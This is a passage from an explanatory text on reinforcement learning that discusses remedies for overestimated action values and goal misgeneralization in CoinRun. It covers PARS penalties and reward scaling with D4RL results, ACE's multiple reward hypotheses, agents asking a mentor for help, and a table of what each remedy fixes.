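This can also distort the values of recorded actions. If we fit the straight line with this penalty and ã = 1, its slope becomes 0.6 − 30α. The line still rises when α = 0.01, so the agent picks 1, but it falls when α = 0.03, so the agent prefers 0. Both actions are worth nothing, and no setting of α makes the agent prefer 0.4. A neural network can fit a curve, but its updates also spread to similar actions.

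*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) proposes a method, PARS, that places the penalty much further away. It adds a term for actions a_far that the robot could never perform, typically 100 to 1,000 times beyond its limits:

[Q(s,a) − target]² + α[Q(s,a_far) − Q_min]², where Q_min = c r_min / (1 − γ)

Here r_min is the lowest reward, and c is a factor by which PARS multiplies all rewards. The penalty trains the network to give lower estimates beyond the data. Applying the penalty close to the feasible actions hurt performance.

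The reward factor works through the dot product between gradients. Multiplying all rewards by c doesn't change which policy is best, but the network must now represent larger differences in value between similar actions. Because layer normalisation fixes the scale of the network's activity, the network has to learn finer distinctions. The researchers found that the gradient for a recorded action at the edge of the data then became less similar to the gradients for actions beyond it, so raising the recorded action's value raised the others less. Scaling the rewards helped only in combination with layer normalisation.

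The PARS paper illustrates this with a function that rises with distance from a central point, using data only from near the centre. With layer normalisation and c = 100, the network's estimates outside the data stayed low. The true values there were higher than any in the data, so an agent that followed these estimates would have missed the best actions. PARS is designed to keep such estimates low despite this error, because the data can't show whether values continue to rise.

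The table gives average scores on D4RL, a standard benchmark for offline learning. A score of 0 corresponds to a random policy and 100 to an expert. Besides AntMaze, the table covers Adroit, in which a robot hand manipulates objects, and MuJoCo, in which simulated robots run or hop.

| Method | How it deals with untried actions | AntMaze | Adroit | MuJoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-N | Uses the lowest estimate from many critics | 0.0 | 22.0 | 76.3 |
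| TD3+BC | Penalises the policy for leaving the recorded actions | 20.5 | 64.7 | 58.2 |
| IQL | Learns values from recorded actions only | 50.7 | 69.3 | 59.9 |
| CQL | Lowers the values of unseen actions | 40.8 | 54.0 | 60.8 |
| ReBRAC | Penalises unfamiliar actions in both actor and critic | 60.6 | 75.0 | 71.0 |
| PARS | Scales rewards and penalises infeasible actions | 81.6 | 79.9 | 77.3 |

Taking the minimum of several critics' estimates, as SAC-N does, can work well for running and hopping yet fail completely in mazes. PARS did best in all three groups, and its lead was greatest in the two largest mazes, where it averaged 59 and no other method in the table exceeded 14. However, PARS builds on TD3+BC and also uses the minimum of 4 to 10 critics, so its scores don't come from the two new components alone. The researchers tuned it over about ten settings and took most of the other methods'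 scores from earlier papers.

Scaling the rewards raised IQL's score in one of the largest mazes from 13 to 37. Adding the penalty made almost no further difference, as we would expect, because IQL learns only from recorded actions.

Pessimism is less useful once an agent can act, because acting lets it correct its own overestimates. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that these errors can even help exploration. But some protection against them still helps. PARS reached an average of 95 in AntMaze after 300,000 further steps of acting, and learning became unstable when the researchers removed the penalty during this stage.

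### Keeping more than one possible goal

None of these value-based remedies lets an agent determine whether the reward came from the coin or from the end of the level. An agent can, however, keep several explanations of the reward instead of settling on one. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested this in *CoinRun* with a proprietary algorithm called ACE.

The agent first learned from levels with the coin at the right-hand end. It then explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, without receiving any reward. ACE compared the new images with the rewarded and unrewarded images from training and produced two possible reward functions. Both fitted the training levels, but one rewarded reaching the right-hand end and the other reaching the coin.

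A person could then choose between two images, each typical of one reward function. The agent trained for another 100,000 steps in the new levels, with the chosen function supplying the reward. In another version, nobody chose, and the agent maximised the average of the two functions. Armstrong and colleagues tested the agents on 50,000 levels:

| Agent | Levels in which it reached the coin |
|---|---|
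| Simple program that always moves right | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, average of both reward functions | 65.42% |
| ACE, reward function chosen by a person | 71.70% |

The first row shows how often an agent gets the coin by accident. Keeping both hypotheses helped even without human feedback, probably because an agent can often collect the coin on its way to the end. Averaging would help less if the two goals required opposite actions.

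The evidence has clear limits. Armstrong and colleagues work partly for the company that owns ACE, and others can't inspect the algorithm. Unlike the standard agent, the ACE agent trained in the new kind of level. ACE also produced only two candidate reward functions, one of which was right. If neither candidate captures the true goal, the agent can be just as wrong as before, and a person choosing between them can't correct it.

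### Asking for help

An agent could also hand over control when it is unsure. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a standard CoinRun agent. When the agent asked for help, an expert agent trained on levels with randomly placed coins chose the next action. The paper measured the results over 1,000 test levels at different rates of asking for help.

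At first, the agent asked for help when its action probabilities indicated uncertainty, for example when even its most probable action had an unusually low probability. The agent did better with each of five such measures than it did without help. But it mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had already missed the coin, and rarely when it passed the coin. Asking at random times worked significantly better, probably because more of the requests came early in the level.

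An agent's confidence can be a poor guide to whether an action will still earn reward. The two-weight policy approaches the usual place with probability 0.993 when the coin is there and 0.989 when it isn't, so an agent that asked for help whenever its confidence fell below 0.95 would not ask when the coin was missing. The probability reflects how strongly training reinforced the features in view, not whether a reward will follow. Value estimates can mislead in the same way, as when KataGo estimated a 99% chance of winning games that it went on to lose.

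Trinh and colleagues then used an anomaly detector, a program that measures how much an observation differs from those in training. The detector hardly improved on the action probabilities when applied to the raw image, perhaps because a coin takes up so few pixels. It worked better when applied to the agent's internal features, but only about as well as asking for help at random.

To find out what was missing, Trinh and colleagues trained two more policies directly on the test levels to decide when to ask. The policy that received the raw image asked in 11.4% of steps when a coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The policy that received only the agent's internal features asked in 6.1% of steps with a coin and 13.4% without one, mostly near ledges. They conclude that the agent's features don't represent the coin at all. The result suggests this, but asking near ledges was also a good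 strategy because many coins were on them. Training a classifier to detect the coin from the same features would be a more direct test.

Both policies did far better than the other methods, so well-timed requests can help a lot. But the policies learned from levels that an agent normally wouldn't have before deployment. Help also takes up a supervisor's time, and Trinh and colleagues didn't reduce the agent's reward to account for that.

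### Why repairing one network may not repair the other

The remedies act on different parts of the agent:

| Remedy | What it changes | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Varied levels or levels with high regret | Policy and value function | Proxies that no training level separates from the goal |
| Double or minimum estimators | Value function | Errors that both estimates share, and proxies in the policy |
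| Conservative values, infeasible-action penalties | Value function | Good untried actions look bad, and proxies remain |
| Staying close to the data | Choice of actions, and the value targets if the restriction applies there | The agent copies a proxy that the data contain |
| Several reward hypotheses | Reward, and through further training both networks | The true goal is missing from the list |
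| Asking for help | Neither network, since someone else chooses the action | The agent is confident and doesn't ask |

Correcting the order of the action values fixes a Q-learning agent, but it may not fix an actor's error. The two-weight policy learned to rely on location even though every advantage in its training was correct, so a better critic could not have changed its updates. Giving the actor and critic separate networks doesn't add the levels missing from training either.

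Conversely, a restriction can correct the policy but leave the value function wrong. In the straight-line example with bootstrapping, the estimates settled at 5.77 for a = 0.4 and 6.13 for a = 1. If we keep these estimates but forbid the agent to take unrecorded actions, it picks 0.4 in every step and obtains a return of 2.4, close to the maximum of 2.5. But its estimate for 0.4 is still more than double that return, and its value function still ranks a = 1 highest, so the agent goes back to that worthless action as soon as we lift the restriction.
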